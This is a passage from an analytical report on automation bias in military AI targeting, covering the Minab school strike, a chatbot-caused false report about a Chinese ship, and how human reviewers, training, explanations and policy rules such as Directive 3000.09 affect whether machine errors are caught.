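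No official version of the findings seems to have appeared by early December. DeCamp, writing for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, relays a Bloomberg report that Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In an exchange posted by the journalist Rupar (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a reporter on 20 October that the investigation was still going on.

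The investigators' conclusions about AI are therefore known only through leaks, which have changed over time. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people. Erfan's (2026) *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from a newsletter hostile to the administration, reported that by September Bloomberg's sources were listing "overreliance" on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts.

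These reports conflict less than their headlines suggest, because relying too heavily on AI is a human mistake. Suppose Maven took the entry "naval facility" from the database and ranked the building as a target. The software would have worked as designed, but the database would have been wrong. A planner would have overtrusted the software if they assumed that a building on Maven's list had recently been checked by someone. That sequence fits the leaks, but nobody outside the investigation can confirm it.

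The public doesn't know what Maven displayed about the building, whether it indicated the age of its data, or how long anyone spent on the target. EconoTimes reports that retired general David Petraeus said in October he believed a person had made the final decision. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

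Reports also disagree about what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did when it worked with Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that it "does not directly create targets" but helps other software identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Claude had anything to do with the school.

People could have made the same mistake without AI. The error in the database was years old, and The Decoder notes that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years out of date. But planners using Maven had 1,000 targets to deal with on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose the weapons. With faster software, an old record can lead to a strike before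 anyone has looked at a current picture.

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir, Maven's main contractor, upgraded the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could work, but a second check helps only if it uses different information from the first. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with a service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine, and in Minab a map showing a playground might have been enough.

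If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staffing cuts look like an example of the substitution myth. Erfan's summary describes an AI system doing work that used to take human analysts hours. In those hours, the analysts may also have noticed things that nobody had listed as part of the job, such as a playground in a supposed naval base. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, blamed people more directly, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

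### A false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China. Lillis and Cohen first reported the error for CNN in September, and ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes it in detail.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated the report. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

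*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US military prepared to intercept a ship because of an intelligence report about its cargo. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN didn't specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

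Keating points out that nobody has explained publicly what made officials look again, or which evidence exposed the mistake. The explanation matters because it would be reassuring to learn that a routine check catches such reports every time, but not that one sceptical officer happened to ask the right question. The military has published no inquiry, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command answered CNN's questions.

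Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. It fits the other officers less well, since they may not have known that AI was involved. They trusted a document in a familiar format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence. The analyst used AI to format the report, which made it look as if someone had done that work and removed a cue that might have made readers suspicious.

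Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their sources, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from. The mistaken belief here resembles the substitution myth, because a chatbot can produce a report that looks like an analyst's, but the analyst still has to check whether it is true.

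### Overtrust, bad data and commanders' choices

The table separates what operators did from the data they had and the decisions that others had made.

| Case | Did operators overtrust a machine? | Problems with data or labels | Choices by commanders and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Yes, as their training encouraged | Wrong labels on both aircraft | Broad classification rules, largely automatic operation and poor training |
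| *Vincennes* | Probably not: they misread or misreported largely correct data | A code from another aircraft, and possibly a reused track number | Firing on spoken reports that the ship's own data contradicted |
| Gaza | Disputed | About one name in ten wrong in the reported check | Thresholds, attacks on homes and the number of civilian deaths accepted |
| Minab | Reportedly, but the findings are unpublished | A target entry years out of date | A very fast campaign, reported staffing cuts and possibly no vetting |
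| Chinese ship | Yes, at least the analyst | A false identification of the cargo | Preparing to board before anyone had checked the report |

One way to weigh these causes is to ask what operators would have done if they had trusted the machine exactly as much as its reliability warranted. The analyst would have checked the chatbot's answer about the ship, and the false report would probably never have gone out. A Patriot crew might have waited for the label to change, although they would have had only a minute to decide whether to risk their lives on a doubt about it. The crew of the *Vincennes* would have relied more on the recorded altitude.

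In Gaza, an officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong could do little with that knowledge if orders allowed only 20 seconds for each name. At Minab, much depends on whether the people who approved the strike had a current picture of the building and time to look at it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. A system that performs as programmed can still send a missile to a school if its data are wrong.

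These cases don't show how often machine judgement fails in war, because they are known only because something went wrong. Any failure rate also depends on what is counted. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Counting all of these as engagements gives a failure rate of two in 11, or 18 percent. But the Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot units may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly plane. Measured against those chances, the failures were extremely rare. The 18 percent figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular launch was justified, while the rate per observation is more useful to a pilot about to fly past a battery.

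Maven is harder to assess. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Minab alone does not establish an error rate of one in 13,500. The world heard about that strike because more than a hundred children died, but a strike on an empty warehouse that the software had listed as a barracks might never become public. Also, not every wrong strike would be caused by Maven.

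Comparing strikes before and after an army adopts AI would provide better evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they had reduced harm to civilians. Its headline makes the stronger claim that harm increased. However, the United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so some or all of any increase could have come from the new rules.

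## Can a person who must approve each attack catch the machine's mistakes?

A person can catch some of a machine's mistakes, occasionally a very dangerous one. Officers called off the boarding of the Chinese ship after rechecking the report it was based on. But a person probably also approved the strike on the school at Minab. Someone who must approve each attack can refuse it, but also needs a way to tell which attacks to refuse.

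### What a useful check requires

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person can oversee a machine effectively only if they have causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions, including a willingness to make the effort. Someone who approves attacks therefore needs time, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to judge that evidence, the authority to refuse and no penalty for refusing. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly calls for training, time, authority and institutional support.

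A person can still formally approve every attack when any of these is missing. Suppose software has labelled a warehouse a weapons store, and an officer must approve the strike.

The officer who must approve an attack may have to answer before she has opened the photographs. She can recognise a tank in a clear picture within seconds, but she may need hours to find out whether a clinic has moved into a warehouse.

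An officer asked to approve an attack on a warehouse may look it up in the database that the software used. If she does, she will find the same entry, even if it is ten years out of date. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the town would be a better test, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers under time pressure will struggle to verify recommendations independently.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI product. The advice was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the advice was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

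An officer also has to know how the machine will respond to her decision. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army put Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. The officer who took that step before the loss of the Hornet apparently didn't realise its effect.

The officer may lack the authority to stop an attack, for example if the "refuse" button only sends the target to a superior who approves it anyway. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone crash, than people with one. An officer whose refusals change nothing may therefore stop trying to understand the targets.

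The person approving attacks should face no penalty for refusing one. A penalty can be as small as having to write a paragraph to justify each refusal but not each approval, or a commander asking why the day's total is down. Motivation matters even without a penalty. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out that people who oversee a very accurate system can come to feel useless.

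If these conditions are missing, the officer may still take the blame when a strike goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### Fourteen minutes for each target

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours and always has ten reviewers on duty. The pace is realistic. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits its software with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, although the number of strikes settled at a lower level after the first days. The reviewers have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per target.

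That is 43 times as long as the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described, and it would be ample time to compare a label with a photograph. But the real figure would be lower. If meetings, meals and messages take up a third of the reviewers' time, each target gets 9.6 minutes. If 500 of the targets arrive within four hours, each of those gets 4.8 minutes at most. Some checks also depend on other people. A reviewer who asks for a new satellite picture may wait until the next day, and more time with the old picture won't help.

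Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts. If the headquarters has only ten in total, about three are on duty at a time and each target gets less than five minutes of review.

Stanley (2026), who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Pentagon's targeting software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He didn't specify which steps now take seconds. Software that finds a target in seconds could leave people more time to check it, but if the approval also takes seconds, there is hardly any check.

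Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before a weapon attacks autonomously, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the studies it cites measured how quickly drivers take in the traffic around them, which is much easier than working out what a building is for. At five seconds each, one person could approve all 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The group accepts that time alone isn't enough, and designed the rule for weapons rather than lists of buildings.

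### How many wrong targets get through?

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong targets but also refuse 5 percent of the right ones. They stop 15 strikes on wrong targets and approve the other 35. They also refuse 47 or 48 of the 950 right targets. The share of strikes that hit a wrong target falls from 5 percent to 3.7 percent.

The number of wrong targets struck is

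number of targets × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the fifth row, which changes two.

| Case | Wrong targets struck | Right targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 35 | 47 or 48 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of wrong targets | 20 | 47 or 48 |
| Reviewers refuse only 1% of right targets | 35 | 9 or 10 |
| The machine makes half as many errors | 17 or 18 | 49 |
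| The machine makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 10% | 22 or 23 | 49 |
| The army reviews half as many targets | 17 or 18 | 24 |

The catch rate matters most in judging the reviewers because it determines how many of the machine's mistakes they stop. The rate at which they refuse right targets affects how much the check hinders the army, but not the number of wrong strikes. In the fifth row, the army loses some of the benefit of a better machine because of the reliability paradox.

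The overall approval rate is nearly useless for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes. The reviewers in the original example approved about 94 percent of the list. If they had refused the same number of targets at random, they would have caught about three of the 50 wrong ones, but with perfect judgement they could have caught all 50.

Reviewers can catch more mistakes simply by becoming more suspicious, but then they refuse more right targets as well. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, describes this trade-off. It assumes that each target gives a reviewer some feeling of doubt, that wrong targets give more doubt on average, and that the reviewer refuses any target whose doubt exceeds a threshold. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of target, the distance between the two averages is

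d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A larger d′ means that reviewers are better at telling right targets from wrong ones. If they keep the same d′ but lower their threshold until they catch 60 percent of the wrong targets, they will refuse about 19 percent of the right ones, or 183. They stop 15 more wrong strikes and give up about 136 more right ones.

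Better evidence or training could reduce this drawback by increasing d′. Letting reviewers hold a target for another look also reduces it, but this works better for a warehouse than for a mobile missile launcher, which may have moved by the next day.

In the original example, the reviewers catch 15 mistakes, but only about a quarter of their refusals are correct. A commander who looked into the refusals could easily conclude that the reviewers were too cautious and tell them to refuse less, which could let some of those mistakes through.

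### Is approval only a formality?

Critics of military AI argue that speed and volume turn approval into a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

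Some evidence comes from real decisions in Catalonia's prison system. Officials there use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend, and they can confirm or change its rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an investigation which found that officials disagreed with the program only 3.2 percent of the time. Only 18 percent of the inmates the program rated as high risk went on to reoffend, but the officials probably didn't know that figure.

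This may not be rubber-stamping, although it looks like it. If the program rates most inmates as low risk and few of those reoffend, officials could nearly always agree with it and usually be right. "High risk" could also be a fair description of an 18 percent chance of reoffending, if that is well above average. Like the 94 percent approval rate in the invented example, the agreement rate doesn't show how many mistakes people catch.

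Kahn agrees that merely putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. But she thinks armed forces can do better than most organisations, because they can test equipment before using it and control their users' training and procedures. Some experiments support her. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, and the Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human analysts.

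Selten and colleagues (2023) also found no general tendency to follow the machine among 124 police officers. The officers tended to accept recommendations that fitted their own judgement and doubt the others. Such officers would catch errors that surprised them but miss a wrong label that fitted what they already believed. For example, an analyst who expects to find a naval base may not question a database that lists one.

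The critics and Kahn are partly describing different situations. The critics worry about a reviewer who has five seconds and no other evidence, while Kahn describes what a well-run force could arrange. The Pentagon's account doesn't show which is closer to current practice. Stanley writes that Maven's engineers built tools that "amplify human judgment", but gives no figures for the mistakes people caught.

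The effect of time pressure is also more complicated than the critics suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it did seem to make it more severe, because people gave the AI's wrong answers more weight. In an experiment with 40 people, Cao and colleagues (2023) separated the time participants had to study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion from the time they had to decide afterwards. Participants stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time afterwards, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer beforehand. So 14 minutes may help a reviewer more if they spend some of it looking at the target before seeing the machine's label.

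### Asking for the person's judgement first

Agudo and colleagues tested this idea by giving 150 people three invented criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, and the other half judged it afterwards.

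In the third case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong verdict were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw it first. The people who judged first were then shown the verdict, and both groups had to confirm or change their answers. After that, only 43.2 percent of the people who judged first were right, compared with 34.2 percent of the other group, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

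Judging first therefore produced better judgements, but most of the benefit disappeared once people saw the machine's answer. An army could keep more of the benefit by recording the first judgement and sending any disagreement to someone else, instead of asking the same officer to reconsider. That could create a lot of extra work, because many disagreements would be the person's mistake. In the two cases where the AI was right, only 35.1 percent of the people who judged without its help got both right, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had seen its verdicts.

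Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong verdict outright, while 67 chose "medium probability" of guilt. The AI's mistake mostly made people unsure. An unsure judge could reasonably ask for more evidence, but an officer whose screen offers only "approve" and "refuse" has to choose one despite the doubt. This is another reason to let reviewers put a target on hold.

A follow-up with 260 people used nine cases with clearer evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who had already seen it put it at 28. Both groups leaned towards innocence, so the wrong advice weakened the second group's judgement without reversing it.

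Research in other fields has found similar results. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer or ask for it. These people relied less on the AI's wrong answers than people who simply saw an explanation or a measure of uncertainty. But they still relied on wrong answers too much, and they liked the system less because it took more effort. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall but were misled more by its errors. Some doctors who judged first clung to their own answer, and others became too trusting after the AI agreed with them.

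Another way to keep a person's judgement independent is to ask a narrower question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's two best answers helped them where it was right but didn't meaningfully help where it was wrong. This problem didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. Similarly, a targeting officer could look at a recent photograph and answer "What is this building used for?" without knowing that the software had called it a weapons store.

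### When explanations help and when they mislead

Explanations tend to make people accept more of what the machine recommends, which can cure distrust but also deepen overtrust. Suppose officers accept 70 percent of the 950 right targets on the invented list and 40 percent of the 50 wrong ones. When the software starts to explain its choices, acceptance rises to 85 percent for right targets and 60 percent for wrong ones.

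| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right targets accepted | 665 | 807 or 808 |
| Wrong targets accepted | 20 | 30 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 695 | 827 or 828 |

With the explanations, the officers make far more correct decisions, but wrong strikes have risen by half. A trial that measured only overall accuracy would miss that rise and make the explanations look like a success. Whether they are worth using depends on how much worse it is to strike a wrong target than to miss a right one.

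The Israeli experiment may be an example of the helpful effect, since more detailed information removed the officers' extra reluctance to act on software. It didn't test whether the detail helped them recognise bad recommendations. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested this with 41 clinicians checking chemotherapy prescriptions, and found that offering several kinds of explanation didn't significantly improve their ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

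An explanation is more useful when it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help and found that explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was simple. Checking a proposed route through a large maze is much quicker than finding one. In the warehouse example, a dated photograph of lorries unloading missiles would help an officer more than a fluent paragraph about "patterns consistent with military use".

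Similarly, displaying sources lets a reviewer discover that an entry is old or that three reports all repeat the same informer. But checking the sources takes time, and a long list can impress someone who doesn't open any of them.

Showing reviewers which targets the software is less certain about can help them decide where to spend their time. Suppose the software marks 200 of the 1,000 targets as doubtful, and these include 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The ten reviewers could spend half their time on the doubtful targets, giving each 36 minutes, and still have nine minutes for each of the others. But if the software gives its worst mistakes high confidence scores, reviewers will spend less time on those mistakes than before. This is likely to happen when the scores are computed from an out-of-date database.

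### Training, test errors and second reviewers

Patriot crews trained with drills that rarely taught them to doubt the computer. The evidence is mixed on whether training with realistic machine failures would help. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that researchers have had little success with exposing people to failures, teaching them about automation bias or prompting them to verify answers. One difficulty is that people sometimes look at evidence that contradicts the machine and still don't notice the contradiction.

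*Check the box!*, a study of software that recommends job applicants, is more encouraging. It describes a flight-simulator experiment in which people who learned about automation bias, and were urged to verify the system, did better than others. In its own experiment with 93 people, those who knew the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming an officer who is accountable for each strike, which may be right for other reasons but won't necessarily make that officer better at catching errors.

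Training can also make people trust a machine too little. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors with it but underestimated what it could do. Realistic training would therefore have to include the machine's successes in roughly the right proportion to its failures, and show crews afterwards which evidence would have exposed each failure.

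Planted test errors let an army measure how often the people approving attacks catch mistakes. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. An army could similarly slip a known school into a list of supposed barracks and see whether anyone rejects it.

A few planted errors aren't enough to measure reviewers' catch rate reliably. If reviewers catch six of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21 to 40 percent. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. But reviewers might learn to recognise the fakes, and the army would have to make certain that a planted target never reached a weapon. There is little evidence on how far planted errors would reduce wrong strikes, so the case for using them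 in targeting rests on what they can measure.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of approvals and requiring a written reason for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing. If both need a reason, refusing no longer takes a little more work than approving, though reviewers in a hurry may paste in the same reason every time. An audit can reveal that, as well as patterns that someone reviewing one target at a time would miss. Gaube and colleagues call looking for such patterns systemic oversight. For example, an auditor who compared 500 cases could notice that the software kept marking aid workers as fighters.

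A second reviewer, like a second piece of software, helps most by making different mistakes from the first. Suppose, in the original example, that a second person reviews everything the first approves, with the same error rates but making mistakes independently. The number of wrong targets struck falls from 35 to 24 or 25, while the number of right targets refused rises from 47 or 48 to about 93. If the second reviewer sees the same label and old photograph as the first, and so catches only a tenth of the wrong targets the first missed, 31 or 32 are still struck.

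A second reviewer may not catch the mistakes that the first one misses. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, and Skitka's follow-up experiment also found no benefit from a co-pilot. A second reviewer should therefore work from different evidence, without seeing either the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. A second review requires either more people or cutting the time for each review from 14.4 minutes to 7.2.

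### Slowing down

A slower tempo has the most predictable effect on the number of wrong strikes. If an army strikes half as many targets and nothing else changes, it makes half as many mistakes. The ten reviewers also have 28.8 minutes for each target, so they may catch more of the remaining mistakes, but not if they only spend longer looking at the same bad record.

Slower review lets some targets escape and may prolong the fighting. An air-defence crew can't slow down, because it must act before the missile arrives. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, but a force that wants 1,000 targets a day would need either many more reviewers or much less thorough reviews.

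Much of this conflict between speed and careful review disappears for fixed targets, because people can review a building long before anyone wants to strike it. The school at Minab had been in the target database for years. Ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts, with about three on duty at a time, could spend an hour on each of 1,000 buildings in about two weeks. Each building would then need only a short final check, mainly for anything that had changed.

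### Machines that people can follow and redirect

Most of these remedies add a reviewer to software that already exists. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues would start earlier, by designing the machine around how it and its operators will depend on each other, which they call designing for interdependence. The designers break a job into small steps and ask, for each step, who could do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. The answers determine what the machine must display and which instructions it must accept.

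People should be able to observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it while it works. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that nothing is worse than a supposedly smart machine that can't report what it is doing, why, or when it will finish, except perhaps one that doesn't respond to directions when something goes wrong.

For the officer reviewing the warehouse, observable software would display which database entry it had used and the date of its newest photograph. Predictable software would make clear what happens after she presses "approve". The Patriot battery that shot down the Hornet was not predictable in this way. With directable software, she could refuse a single target or tell the software to set aside every building without a photograph from the past month, which might remove dozens of mistakes at once.

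Interdependence also allows the machine to check the person. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people make the main decision and use AI for a second opinion. The officer would decide from the photographs that the warehouse was a weapons store, and the software would then show that a clinic had registered at the same address. Armies would lose some of the speed they want from the software, since people would have to find the targets or at least assess them unaided.

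Some evidence supports the approach, but little of it comes from tasks that resemble targeting. Johnson and colleagues' game with coloured blocks supports their diagnosis, but it didn't test a more communicative partner. In 2013, a team that included Johnson and used this method won a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to control a simulated humanoid robot over a poor data link. Beating other expert teams is impressive, but the winners may also have had better programmers or more practice.

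Experiments with simulated uncrewed vehicles test more directly whether people catch errors. Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested 142 people and found that useful information about the reasons for a recommendation could make them rely less on the machine. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave 160 students feedback meant to adjust their trust in a similar system, but it didn't help them recognise bad advice. Observability therefore has some laboratory support, as long as the display contains information people can use. The case for directability in targeting still rests mostly on argument.

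## What do the myths and overtrust imply for delegating lethal decisions to machines?

Training and better displays can make a targeting machine safer to use, but an army still has to decide whether a machine should choose whom to kill. Campaigners want a treaty against autonomous weapons. US policy accepts such weapons if commanders keep an appropriate degree of human judgement, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Some critics worry more about decision-support software, because rules written for autonomous weapons mostly don't cover it.

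All four positions draw on evidence about how machines and people fail. Some of their arguments would weaken if machines became reliable enough, but others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### The case for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society groups, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the coalition, wants the treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

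Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law of war requires attackers to anticipate a weapon's effects well enough to limit them. An army that can't anticipate how a system will behave therefore can't use it lawfully, even if a particular attack harms no civilians. The argument covers military AI in general, but it applies at least as well to a weapon that nobody can correct after activation.

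The evidence supports a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people or vehicles in cities, where recognition software can fail badly as soon as the surroundings change. It gives much less support to a ban on a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water, because the gun works within a narrow range of conditions and the navy can test it in most of them. So the evidence favours limits on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and against which targets. A treaty could set these limits without banning every autonomous weapon.

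In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, draws a similar line from experience. He recalls that in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds might have detected a contradiction. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he wants a person to decide in close combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

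Ramos argues that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement there, however much data or computing power it has. This is a forecast, and confident forecasts about the limits of AI have often proved wrong. His story also slightly weakens his argument, since human judgement failed in it despite nearly every advantage a commander could want. But the story supports his narrower proposal that machines should inform the decision.

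Campaigners also want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, which the evidence on overtrust suggests is difficult to secure. If a treaty only required a person to approve each attack, a state could comply by employing an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds. Human Rights Watch anticipates this by asking for speed and scale to stay within users' cognitive capacities, and for people rather than software to make the decisions in practice, not just on paper. Those conditions would be hard to verify from outside, but they would do more good than only requiring a human in the loop.

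### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Rosen and Anderson-Samways still treat it as current in 2026. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, because the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

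The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. It exempts some, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The directive deals with overtrust mainly through testing, design and training:

- Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
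- The controls must make sense to trained operators, display the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Operators and commanders must learn what the system can and can't do.

These requirements fit the human-factors evidence well. The rule on testing addresses the belief that good performance carries over from one setting to another, and clearer controls might have helped the officer whose Patriot battery fired on the Hornet. But a testing rule protects people only if officials are prepared to delay a weapon that does badly, which the Army didn't do with Patriot.

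"Appropriate" can also be interpreted loosely. The directive sets no minimum time for judgement, so a commander who wants to strike 1,000 targets a day could conclude that a few seconds per target is appropriate.

The Pentagon is now pushing for faster adoption. In September 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that the defense secretary wanted to create a twelfth combatant command, the highest level of US operational command, for autonomous warfare. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the next steps in setting it up. A new command doesn't loosen the directive, and it could bring together people who know how these weapons fail. But because the command's purpose would be to use autonomous weapons, its staff may find it awkward to report that one isn't ready.

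### Arkin's comparison with real soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued since the 2000s that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier instead of a real one. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

Arkin argues that a robot needn't protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target. He says it also has no anger, fear or wish for revenge, and can combine information from many sensors without making the mistake the crew of the *Vincennes* apparently made, of distorting data to fit what they expected. He proposed that such robots carry an "ethical governor", named after the governor on a steam engine. This software would block any attack that broke the rules its designers had encoded.

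Arkin doesn't think existing machines can follow the law of war as well as people do, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

His standard of comparison is right. If soldiers wrongly attack civilians in 10 of 100 engagements and a robot would do so in five, a commander who rejects the robot because it makes mistakes is choosing more civilian deaths. Waymo's safety record shows that a machine can outperform people at a task where many experts expected it to struggle.

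But the argument is about what these weapons could do, and there isn't enough evidence that they do it. Waymo could count its crashes over millions of miles, while an army often can't establish whom it killed. An ethical governor also blocks only the violations it detects, so a rule against attacking schools won't protect a school that the database lists as a naval facility.

Arkin's robot will hold its fire only if its buyer wants it to. An army with few robots might program them to shoot early to avoid losing them. Even if robots replace frightened soldiers, a commander still chooses where to switch them on and can overtrust them. Unless Arkin's comparison includes the commander's errors as well as the soldier's, the hope that a robot removes human error repeats one of the myths.

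### The software that escapes the weapons rules

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, to software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, goes further and asks states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place (Guyot and Moyes, 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*). Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots have called for a similar moratorium, separately from their campaign for a treaty.

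They reason that armies already use this software on a large scale and that officers tend to approve its recommendations without real scrutiny, which makes their approval a weak safeguard. The claim about scale is well supported, but the one about officers is less certain because military participants in experiments resisted machine advice well.

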